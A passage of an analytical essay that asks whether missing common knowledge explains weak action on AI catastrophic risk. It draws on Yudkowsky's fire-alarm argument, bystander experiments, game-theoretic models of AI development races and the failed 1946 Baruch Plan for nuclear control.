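# Is missing common knowledge what holds back action on AI risk?

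## The no-fire-alarm argument and the explanations that compete with it

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers believe that future systems could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, either because their makers lose control of them or because somebody uses them as weapons. Others think the danger is remote. Warnings have circulated for years, and people have long argued about why they have not had more effect. One explanation is that people lack common knowledge. Many may be worried, but none can be sure that the others are worried too, or that they would think it reasonable to act.

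The best-known version of this explanation comes from a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. He predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would arrive without a "fire alarm". By that he meant a signal that makes it common knowledge that acting on a danger is socially acceptable.

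### Three states of knowledge

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. For example, ten colleagues might attend a weekly meeting that each privately considers a waste of time. Each sees the other nine taking notes and concludes that they find it useful.

Now suppose an assistant polls the ten and sends the result to each of them separately, without mentioning that anyone else will get it. All ten know that the whole group finds the meeting useless, but none knows that the others know. Game theorists call this mutual knowledge. If the assistant instead reads the result aloud with everybody in the room, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is common knowledge, and it lets any of them propose scrapping the meeting without the risk of standing alone.

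### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's evidence comes from social psychology. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room, then let white smoke in through a wall vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% went out to report the smoke. When a student sat with two confederates whom the experimenters had told to ignore it, 10% reported it.

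The groups of three genuine students matter most because nobody in them was acting. If each student had behaved like the students who sat alone, somebody would have reported the smoke in over 98% of groups (1 − 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). Somebody reported it in three of the eight groups (38%). Only one of the 24 students spoke up in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant. Those who stayed in the room said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapor, and two students in different groups thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly.

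Yudkowsky thinks that embarrassment kept them in their seats. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person puts on a calm face while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. In his view, a ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and he could not remember a single alarm that had gone with a real fire. Yet people leave more readily for an alarm than for smoke. If doubt about the fire held them back, they should hesitate more over the alarm. He concludes that they leave when it rings because they know that everyone else has heard it and that nobody will lose face by leaving.

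Latané and Darley themselves leaned toward a somewhat different account, in which people see that others look relaxed and sincerely conclude that there is no danger. The difference matters in practice because people who have misjudged the danger need better evidence, but those who are afraid of looking foolish may already have enough evidence and still not act.

A companion experiment fits the embarrassment account badly. In Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Some believed that they alone could hear it, others that one or four unseen people were also listening. Students responded more slowly the more listeners they believed there were, and only 31% of those who believed there were four others tried to help before the seizure ended. None of these students could see the others' faces or needed to hide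 their own alarm. The experimenters attributed the result to diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less obliged to act when somebody else could. The essay *Bystander Apathy* counts this as one of the two main causes of inaction in groups. The result is awkward for anyone who hopes that shared awareness will produce action, because believing that others had also noticed the emergency made people less likely to act.

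Groups do not always freeze. The podcast Skeptoid describes a cross-national study of video footage of real public conflicts, in which at least one bystander intervened about 90% of the time, and more often when more people were present. Yudkowsky could accept this finding, because a street fight is much less ambiguous than a wisp of smoke. But it suggests that the smoke-filled room experiment only models how groups respond to ambiguous dangers.

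### Why no AI event would play the alarm's part

Yudkowsky was answering people who thought it was too early to work on AGI safety. He argued that they were in effect waiting for some unnamed future event after which everyone would agree it was time to start. He gave several reasons to think no such event would come.

Experts have a poor record of predicting breakthroughs, including their own. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. A researcher who doesn't see how to solve a problem feels the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty. The people who know most determine when a breakthrough happens, while nearly everybody else, including other experts, judges how far off it is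 from more ordinary knowledge and from how hard the work is with this year's tools.

He also doubted that confident forecasts rested on any real model of progress. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far away, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. He also cited a 2017 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Researchers asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 44 years, while those asked about the automation of all occupations, which is nearly the same thing, gave a 50% chance within 121 years. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks because, as readers of the essay noted, the second group had first been asked about particular jobs, and a wish to be consistent with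 those answers could have made their final estimate later.

The argument's central step is that people can interpret AI's successes in more than one way. When the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about AI, but they also learned that a machine could play chess without anything like general intelligence. People could draw either lesson from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. Yudkowsky read it as a sign of fairly general progress, but admitted that anyone could publicly argue the opposite. A skeptic can likewise deny that any new result is a warning sign. Leading researchers said they would be convinced by signs such as knowing how to build AGI with the tools they already had, but those signs would appear only when AGI was practically finished.

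He then offered a test for people who feel too uncertain to act. They imagine a world where everyone, including them, believes that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and agrees on the right policy in that case. If acting now feels much easier, their uncertainty was not about the date. The test is a good way to expose social fear, but people in the imagined world agree about both the danger and what to do, and either agreement could explain why acting feels easier.

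Two other features of the essay limit what it can show about restraint. The alarm it describes as missing is one that would signal when AGI will arrive, but an accident, such as the "AI Chernobyl" one reader proposed, might convince everybody that AI is dangerous without telling them that. Yudkowsky also proposed a "law of continued failure", under which institutions incompetent enough to ignore an obvious problem will not become competent after the next shock. If that is right, missing common knowledge is not the underlying problem, because the same institutions would still be in charge after even the clearest alarm.

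### Katja Grace's critique

Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, agrees that social pressure makes people less cautious, but disputes that alarms solve this problem, even for fires.

People often ignore alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also sounds, and the participant sitting with actors stays put. In another film, people hear an alarm and wait for instructions, then move quickly once a person in a vest tells them to go. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals although they could hear the alarm. This evidence is anecdotal. The professor in the rerun told Grace that the participants were real but that his team never wrote the work up, and a reader suggested that some of the ignored alarms she had collected from Twitter were probably drills.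 Grace infers that if people know others sometimes stay seated when an alarm rings, the ringing can hardly make it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, and this inference is stronger than the anecdotes.

Where alarms do work, Grace thinks they work in several ways at once. They wake people who are asleep, and they make a noise that nobody wants to sit through. They also give a nervous person something impersonal to point to, so that leaving does not put his or her own judgment on trial. In schools and dormitories, anyone who stays behind will have to explain it to someone in authority. Most of these effects come in degrees and need no single moment of universal recognition. AI already has impersonal evidence of this sort, she argues, such as a survey she helped run in which the median machine-learning expert put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, for example human extinction,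 at about 5%. (A reader answered, fairly, that agreeing on 5% is different from agreeing that 5% is serious.)

Her last objection is that people have acted on many dangers without an alarm. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to set limits on recombinant DNA experiments after a few of them had raised worries, and other scientists opposed them to the end. Grace describes the usual process as a ratchet. Someone casually asks whether anyone else smells something, another person sniffs and agrees, a third gets up to look, and concern grows or fades with each exchange. On this view, people don't have to choose between acting before they are convinced and waiting for an alarm that will never come.

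She is not sure that fear of looking frightened is what holds people back. Walking out of a room may feel like a bid to lead the group, which is painful if nobody follows. To tell the two explanations apart, she suggests considering a person who says "I'm just unreasonably cautious" while getting up. Saying this should make it harder to leave if the shame is about fear, and easier if the worry is about claiming status. She guesses that it would make leaving easier. And once a danger has become a political marker, as she thinks happened with climate change and COVID-19, people win approval from their own side for voicing alarm and have little reason to hide it.

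In the best reply to Grace's post, a commenter accepts that alarms rarely occur naturally but sees this as the problem. The commenter argues that means of creating common knowledge take a lot of resources, so people seldom set them up ahead of time, and that the results include Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, global warming and the spread of COVID-19. Grace is not much reassured by her own account either. She writes that the gradual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" and suspects that coordinated action on AI will come too late. But the disasters the commenter lists don't show that an alarm would have prevented them. Testing that requires cases where something like an alarm did go off.

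Another reader observed that nearly everyone has some experience of fire, so an alarm prompts responses they have already learned, whereas nobody has experience of a computer that suddenly becomes far more intelligent than humans. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had made a related point about school fire drills. Both comments suggest that fire alarms work largely because people already know what to do next. Grace runs into the same difficulty with the atomic bomb. She writes that Hiroshima gave the whole world a moment to take nuclear weapons seriously, but that it is unclear what "evacuating" would have meant.

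### Explanations that do not depend on common knowledge

Leaving a burning building is an unusually easy problem. The person who leaves is safer whatever the others do, everybody agrees on the exit, leaving means spending a few minutes in a parking lot, and a fire brigade exists. Restraint in AI may lack all of these advantages, and each missing one could be a different reason why people recognize a danger together and still don't stop.

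Competition is one reason for inaction. A company that pauses may lose customers and staff to a rival, and a government that pauses may fear that an adversary will end up with the stronger systems. A government can impose rules on all the companies in its territory, but no authority has that power over governments. Whether shared recognition of the risk slows a race depends on whether each side would want to stop if it could trust the other to stop.

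People can also agree that a danger is real but disagree about how to respond. Grace gives the example of an attack on an allied country, after which everyone agrees that it is time to act, but some want to flee overseas and others want to bring out the nuclear weapons. When the harm from a technology would be spread across the whole public and the cost of restraint would fall on a few companies, the companies have more reason to organize than the public does, and regulators may lack the staff, expertise or legal powers to do much. Finally, some people may reject the evidence because they distrust whoever presents it or because they hold unwelcome findings to a stricter standard than welcome ones, a habit known as motivated skepticism.

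These explanations lead to different expectations about the period after an alarm.

| Main obstacle | What should follow a widely recognized alarm | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing common knowledge | People who had worried in private speak up, and action follows quickly | Leaders acknowledge the danger to one another and carry on as before |
| Race between firms | Firms admit the danger, point to their competitors and continue, unless a rule binds them all | A leading firm stops alone, at real cost, and stays stopped |
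| Race between states | Governments speed up their own programs and accept limits only if they can check the other side | Rival states hold back without any means of checking |
| Disagreement about remedies | Most people want something done, and rival proposals block one another | One proposal has general support and still fails |
| Diffuse costs and weak regulators | The public approves of rules but gives them low priority; laws come late, narrow or unenforced | Well-funded regulators with clear powers do no better |
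| Distrust of the evidence | People dispute what the event showed, along lines that existed before it | Opponents of action accept the facts |

Several of these obstacles can operate together, and some have similar effects. A race, a disagreement over remedies or a weak regulator would explain statements of concern followed by inaction about equally well. The common-knowledge explanation is hard to test because its defenders can always say after a failure that recognition was not yet universal. Testing it requires deciding beforehand what would count as recognition. A reasonable standard is that the people with the power to act have acknowledged the danger publicly, where the others could hear them and knew that they all could.

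So the details of each case matter more than its outcome. To judge whether common knowledge had much to do with the restraint or faster race that followed, we need to know who recognized the danger and whether they knew that the others recognized it too. We also need to know what a firm or country stood to gain by going ahead alone, whether the parties agreed on a remedy, and who would have had to pay for it and enforce it.

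## What recognizing the danger does to a race

A small game shows when a shared view of the danger restrains rivals. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real company or country.

### Two developers and three levels of danger

Two AI developers each decide, at the same time, whether to race or to pace. Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which the most capable AI systems improve. Leaving the danger aside, each gets a payoff of 3 if both pace and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

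Racing may also cause a catastrophe in which each developer loses D, even one that paced. The chance of catastrophe is q1 if one developer races, q2 if both do, and zero if both pace. The table gives a developer's average payoff minus the expected loss, which is the chance of catastrophe times D.

| What happens | No danger | D = 5, q1 = q2 = 0.1 | D = 20, q1 = q2 = 0.1 | D = 20, q1 = 0.1, q2 = 0.2 |
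|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races, the other paces | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 2 |
| It paces, the other races | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| Both race | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −3 |

When the loss from a catastrophe is 5, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing yields 3.5 instead of 3 if the other paces, and 0.5 instead of −0.5 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 0.5 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get by pacing together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Common knowledge of the danger doesn't change the outcome here, because each developer would race even if it knew exactly what the other knew.

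When the catastrophe means a loss of 20 and a second racer adds no risk, a developer's best choice depends on what the other does. Pacing is better if the other paces (3 versus 2), and racing is better if the other races (−1 versus −2). This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained. If a developer thinks the other will pace with probability p, its expected payoff is 5p − 2 from pacing and 3p − 1 from racing, so it should pace if p is at least 1/2.

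In the last column, a second racer doubles the risk. Pacing is now the better choice for each developer whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other.

These results follow because, before counting the danger, racing earns a developer 1 more than pacing, whether its rival paces (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). Pacing is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents an expected loss of more than 1. With D at 20 and the risk fixed at 10% whether one or both developers race, pacing prevents an expected loss of 2 if the rival also paces, but nothing if the rival races. If the second racer adds another 10%, pacing prevents an expected loss of 2 in both cases.

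The total size of a danger is therefore a poor guide to what rivals will do. They compare the prize with the part of the danger that they can remove by holding back. If the payoff for racing alone were 6 instead of 4, the assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma again, even if the danger stayed the same.

### When it matters what the other side knows

Common knowledge of the danger can change the outcome only in the assurance game. It makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, and where pacing is always the best choice, it is enough for each developer to recognize the danger for itself.

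Suppose both developers privately believe that D is 20, but each thinks the other probably believes it is 5. A developer that believed D was 5 would race, so each expects the other to race and races too. Their mistake about each other's beliefs leaves them with −1 each instead of the 3 they could have had. Yudkowsky's argument fits this situation best. A public event that made the danger common knowledge would remove each side's reason to expect the other to race.

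Even common knowledge that D is 20 might not be enough. A developer that expects the other to race still loses less by racing than by pacing alone, so a race remains a stable outcome. Each developer also needs to expect the other to pace. Inspections might create that expectation, as might pledges that bind each side only once both have pledged. The larger the danger, the less trust they need. At D = 200, a developer should pace if it sees even a 5% chance that the other will. But if it is certain that the other will race, no value of D is large enough to make pacing the better choice.

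Publicity can also do harm. A developer might go slowly because it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If it became common knowledge that the rival thought the danger small, the developer would know that the rival would race, and it would race too.

AI executives' public statements are consistent with both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, read this as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, as in an assurance game. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause by everyone, since it would get a payoff of 3 instead of 0.5. It would act differently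 from a developer in an assurance game only if the others really did pause and it had a chance to pull ahead.

### Models in which a large danger makes restraint possible

Some analysts think that states are in an assurance game. The usual case for a US race to artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) assumes that such AI would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it would raise the chance of war between great powers and of losing control of the systems. It concludes that states face a "trust dilemma" and that cooperation would be in their interest. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, disputes the popular argument that "if we don't build it, they will". That argument would describe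 a prisoner's dilemma only if racing were the better choice even if the other side stopped.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived harm from the added risk, the countries tend to accelerate. If the perceived harm is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, although they may still accelerate. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to such a game could create conditions for cooperation.

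Abraham and colleagues think that the incentives will favor acceleration until there are ways to coordinate "grounded in a common knowledge of the global risks". Their model can't show how much that knowledge contributes, because it assumes both countries have the same information and the same view of the benefits and risks. It does show that two countries can agree completely about the danger and still accelerate. The model also leaves out the most cautious option, not building AGI, because it assumes that one of the two countries is certain to build it. The countries can choose only how fast to go.

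### Tan's cancellation effect

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe has no restraining effect at all. Two players compete to deploy AGI. The leader, who deploys first, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader keeps a share 1 − S of its value V while the follower gets the share S. If the system is unsafe, each of them loses D. Their expected payoffs are:

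- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys once the payoff from leading is at least as large as the payoff from following. The expected loss, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels. The players therefore deploy when V reaches I / ((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that does not include D.

Suppose, for illustration, that the winner takes everything (S = 0), the cost is 1, the chance of a safe system is one half, and D is 10. The players deploy once V reaches 2, although deployment has a positive expected return only above 12. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". At V = 8, leading has an expected payoff of −2 and following has one of −5, so a player deploys despite expecting a loss. Doubling D to 20 raises the top of the region from 12 to 22 and leaves the bottom at 2. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and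 Polborn, 2026) describes a similar region in a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Tan concludes that warning shots, events short of catastrophe that show what a later catastrophe could look like, may persuade everyone that D is larger without changing when they deploy. They can even bring deployment forward. If a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, leading has the added benefit of keeping the rival's system from being first. This benefit equals D times the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. If the player gives its own system a 55% chance of being safe and the rival's 50%, the benefit is 0.5 when D is 10 and 1 when D is 20. The players most worried about the danger can therefore be the most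 eager to deploy first. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI.

The algebra is correct, but it compares leading only with following a rival who deploys anyway. Tan describes the opponent's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred", and gives this as the reason for disagreeing with Abraham and colleagues, in whose model countries choose before the race has begun. In the worked game, Tan's assumption amounts to setting to zero the chance that the other side paces. D then drops out of that game too, unless a second racer adds to the risk.

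In Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence, a state that refrains from a first strike survives if its enemy is also deterred, so waiting has a payoff of about zero and a larger D does discourage an attack. If waiting also had a payoff of zero in the winner-takes-all AGI race, because neither side deployed, players would deploy only when they expected to gain by it, and the suicide region would disappear. The comparison leaves out another benefit of waiting together. In Tan's model, a system is more likely to be safe the longer safety research continues, so two players who both held back would face a smaller risk later.

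Tan notes that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of the danger, which is consistent with the cancellation effect. But an ordinary prisoner's dilemma would produce the same behavior, and so would an assurance game in which neither side trusted the other.

### Who bears the loss

One limit Tan lists is that the model assumes both players lose the same amount in a catastrophe. Unequal losses alone would not stop the loss from canceling out of each player's decision. If one country stood to lose 10 and the other 100, each would still lose its own amount whether it led or followed. The catastrophe affects the decision only if a player loses more by causing it than it would if someone else caused it.

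One of Tan's remedies would require a developer to post a deposit before deployment and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader can lose the deposit, so it does not cancel out. Tan calculates that a deposit of 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, would make the leader as cautious as someone who cared equally about both players, but concedes that nobody could post that much. Smaller deposits would still raise the threshold.

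Equal loss is a reasonable assumption about human extinction, since finishing second would not protect a developer, but it is more doubtful for a smaller accident. A company whose system shut down a power grid would probably face lawsuits and lose customers to its rivals. Suppose the catastrophe in the assurance game did not harm a developer that had paced. Against a racer, pacing would then yield 0 and racing −1, so both developers would pace without needing to trust each other. An accident whose costs fall on the company responsible may therefore do more to restrain developers than a worse one that hurts everyone equally. But if governments responded by restricting the whole industry, careful companies would share the loss.

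### How much winning is worth

Tan's results also depend heavily on the winner-takes-all assumption. In the example with D at 10, letting the follower keep a quarter of the value raises the deployment threshold from 2 to 4. The suicide region disappears when the follower's share reaches about 45%, and at an equal split nobody has a reason to go first. Tan therefore proposes a treaty to share the gains from AGI.

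*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a softer contest, in which arriving early improves a lab's odds of commercial leadership but does not guarantee it. A lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time. A catastrophe caused by any lab ruins them all, but each lab counts only its own share of the risk its speed creates.

In the baseline, three labs each put half their computing power into making AI more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the three labs together, the same stretch would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. Without any rule, making the contest half as decisive would lower the chance from 75% to 49%.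 If one lab alone slowed to the pace of the common rule, the others would slow only partly and the chance would be 57%, so the risk would fall by 27% as much as it would under the rule.

The labs in this model know that the risk is 75%, and they race. This isn't strong evidence that recognizing the danger doesn't help, because Gan chose the racing speed in advance and then worked out how strongly the contest would have to reward speed for labs facing that risk to choose it. Real labs may be racing because they think the risk is lower. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% risk, the reward needed to explain the same race is only about an eighth as large.

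If labs in this weaker contest learned that the risk was really 75%, and each knew that the others had learned it too, Gan's figures imply that they would cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to between 0.3% and 3%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to between 12% and 33%. Gan does not make this calculation, and it relies on the model's assumed inputs, including a 75% risk taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But it shows that the effect of an alarm depends heavily on what the labs believed beforehand. Labs that already accept that the danger is very high and race regardless would learn little from an alarm.

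The number of competitors also matters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts them from safety toward speed and makes catastrophe more likely. In Gan's baseline, the risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four.

### Whether rivals can see each other stop

In many race models, each side makes a single decision. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early example by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams decide how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The paper examines how the risk of disaster depends on the teams' abilities, the enmity between them and what they know. Because each team decides only once, no team can stop, let a rival notice and wait for the rival to follow.

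Researchers connected with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) have looked more closely at the information racers have. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied how safety investment changes when racers are unsure of one another's capabilities, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied a race in which waiting lets the racers learn more. This kind of information differs from knowledge of the danger, since two companies can agree about the risk from advanced AI and still not know who is ahead.

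*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that keep developing until they choose to stop, after which they cannot restart. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the added risk would outweigh the added profit even if its rival had stopped, because a firm that stops there can count on the other to do the same. If the firms learn of a stop too slowly, the first to stop may lose too much before its rival reacts. Racing forever then becomes a stable outcome, which makes disaster certain in the model.

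Trust matters separately from monitoring. When each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop no matter what, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With somewhat more trust, the firms may either stop at once or keep racing until disaster. In this middle range, better monitoring can make matters worse, because a firm that would quickly learn that its rival had stopped may prefer to wait and stop second. If detection becomes fast enough, stopping early is stable again.

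Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let the firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster can happen only while the most capable AI is ahead of it. Three ranges of risk emerge, which correspond roughly to the three versions of the worked game:

- When risk is low, each firm gains more from racing than it loses in added danger, and lasting joint restraint is not an equilibrium.
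- When risk is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Pacing is better for both firms, but a firm that slows down gains nothing lasting if the other keeps racing.
- When risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and an unconditional race is not. The leading firm's progress determines the danger until its rival catches up, so it can make itself safer by slowing down even while the rival races.

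The contrast with Tan is clearest when risk is high. Tan's players cannot reduce the danger by waiting, and here the leader can.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that hide their newest systems until release. A firm can then break an agreement and build a lead before anyone notices. In the intermediate range, firms keep pacing themselves only if the delay before release is short enough, but if the risk is high enough, they do so even with long delays. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

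The firms in both papers already know how the risk grows with capability, so they would learn nothing new about it from an alarm. They can still race to disaster because they lack assurance about how the other will behave. An alarm could help firms that have so far underestimated the risk, by moving them out of the range where only racing is stable. Its timing would also matter, because if the most capable AI is already far ahead of safety research, the leading firm in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* keeps racing. Waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave the firm exposed to the danger in the meantime.

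## Nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1968: a danger everyone saw

Every government learned from the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, that one aircraft could destroy a city. Over the next 22 years, the United States went from a few bombs to more than 31,000, and four other countries built their own. We would expect far more restraint than this if missing common knowledge were what prevents it.

### Leaders acknowledged the danger to one another

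On November 15, 1945, President Truman read reporters a declaration he had signed with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King. The three leaders accepted that there could be "no adequate military defense" against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly on them (Truman Library, 1945). They wanted a United Nations commission to propose ways of removing these weapons from national arsenals. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, backed the idea in December, and the General Assembly created the commission in January 1946.

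Representatives of 12 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then sat in one room in New York and told one another that the bomb threatened everyone. Bernard Baruch, the financier representing the United States, said on June 14 that they had to choose between world peace and world destruction. Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning the bomb. The people with the power to act on the danger could hardly have acknowledged it more fully in public.

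It is less clear whether Stalin saw the danger. In September 1946 he told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. His actions suggest that he took them more seriously. The Soviet Union had run a small atomic project since 1943, and in August 1945 he turned it into a crash program. Hiroshima had shown him both the bomb's danger and its value to the country that had it.

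### The American plan and the Soviet reply

The American proposal grew out of a State Department report of March 1946, named after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who chaired its panel of consultants. The panel first tried to design an inspection system and gave up. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that inspection could not be the main safeguard while nations ran their own atomic industries. A plant that produces fuel for power stations can also produce the explosive for a bomb, so inspectors would have had to guess at a government's intentions.

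The panel therefore wanted an international authority to run the dangerous stages, starting with the uranium mines. Any such plant run by a country would then be an obvious violation. The authority would spread its plants around the world. If a country seized the plants on its territory, the seizure would alert the other countries, which could still use the plants on their own territory.

Baruch kept most of this and added penalties. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He concluded that penalties had to be swift and that no country should be able to veto them in the UN Security Council.

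Gromyko's draft treaty was much simpler. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that evening that countries would promise not to use or make atomic weapons and would destroy their stocks within three months. A committee would consider policing and sanctions. A press report of the same week, National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, adds that each country would have six months to pass its own laws against violations.

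### Where the talks broke down

The two sides moved closer on inspection during 1946. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any checking. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables from Stalin's personal papers, Stalin then told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary", and on November 9 he approved Molotov's proposal for special inspection bodies. By the end of December Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could take everyday decisions by majority vote.

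But inspecting Soviet plants was much less intrusive than owning them. Foreign surveyors looking for uranium would have seen much of a closed country, including its military sites. As late as January 1952, according to an Eisenhower Library chronology hosted by the rights group ICAAD, the Soviet Union offered strict control provided the control body did not interfere in countries' domestic affairs.

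The second dispute was over sanctions. Gromyko argued that the UN Charter required the five great powers to agree on any punishment, and that dropping this rule meant assuming from the start that the great powers would be the ones to cheat. He was right about the assumption, since few other countries could have built a bomb. But the veto probably mattered less than the time spent on it suggests. Punishing a great power would have meant war with or without a vote, and the commission noted in its report that a grave violation might give other countries the right to defend themselves. Delegates privately called Baruch's clause removing the veto "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The clause added little to American security and gave Moscow a respectable reason to reject the plan.

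The hardest question was who would give up the bomb first. Baruch offered to end American bomb production and dispose of existing bombs, but only after the control system was working. Gromyko wanted the bomb banned first. In the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he complained that working out the controls would take a long time and that the Americans were using continued bomb production to put pressure on other countries.

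Each side proposed an order of steps that protected itself and exposed the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and handed over its uranium while the United States still had bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) presented this as an advantage. Its chapter on the transition reassured American readers that if the plan collapsed partway, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

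The commission adopted the American plan on December 30, 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), in the *New York Herald Tribune*, called the vote a triumph for Baruch and the veto the only major point of difference. This was too hopeful, because the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Gromyko's speech there six weeks later opened with another dispute, the order of disarmament. The plan had failed by early 1947.

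### Was the Baruch Plan a serious offer?

Historians disagree about this. Gregg Herken, in *The Winning Weapon* (1980), emphasizes how much American policy relied on the belief that the monopoly would last for many years, which made compromise seem unnecessary. The doubters can find some support in Truman's July 1946 letter to Baruch, which said that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. The US Navy had begun testing atomic bombs on warships at Bikini Atoll that month, during the negotiations.

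In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the departing secretary of war, urged Truman to approach the Soviet Union directly instead of through a large international meeting. He warned that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would deepen Soviet suspicion. Truman didn't follow this advice.

But a more generous offer might have failed too. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Gromyko had reasons to defend his own record, but the timing supports his claim, since the Soviet crash program had begun ten months before Baruch spoke. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko also think Stalin would have done whatever it took to get the bomb. They describe Truman as willing to consider cooperation at first, until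 news of Soviet atomic spies made it politically ruinous.

Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would take the risks that the other required for an agreement, and that still seems the fairest judgment. We cannot know whether the Americans would have handed over their last bombs, because the Soviet Union never tested their willingness to do so.

### The hydrogen bomb

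The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. A few days later, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion, and Truman announced the test in September. His government then had to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

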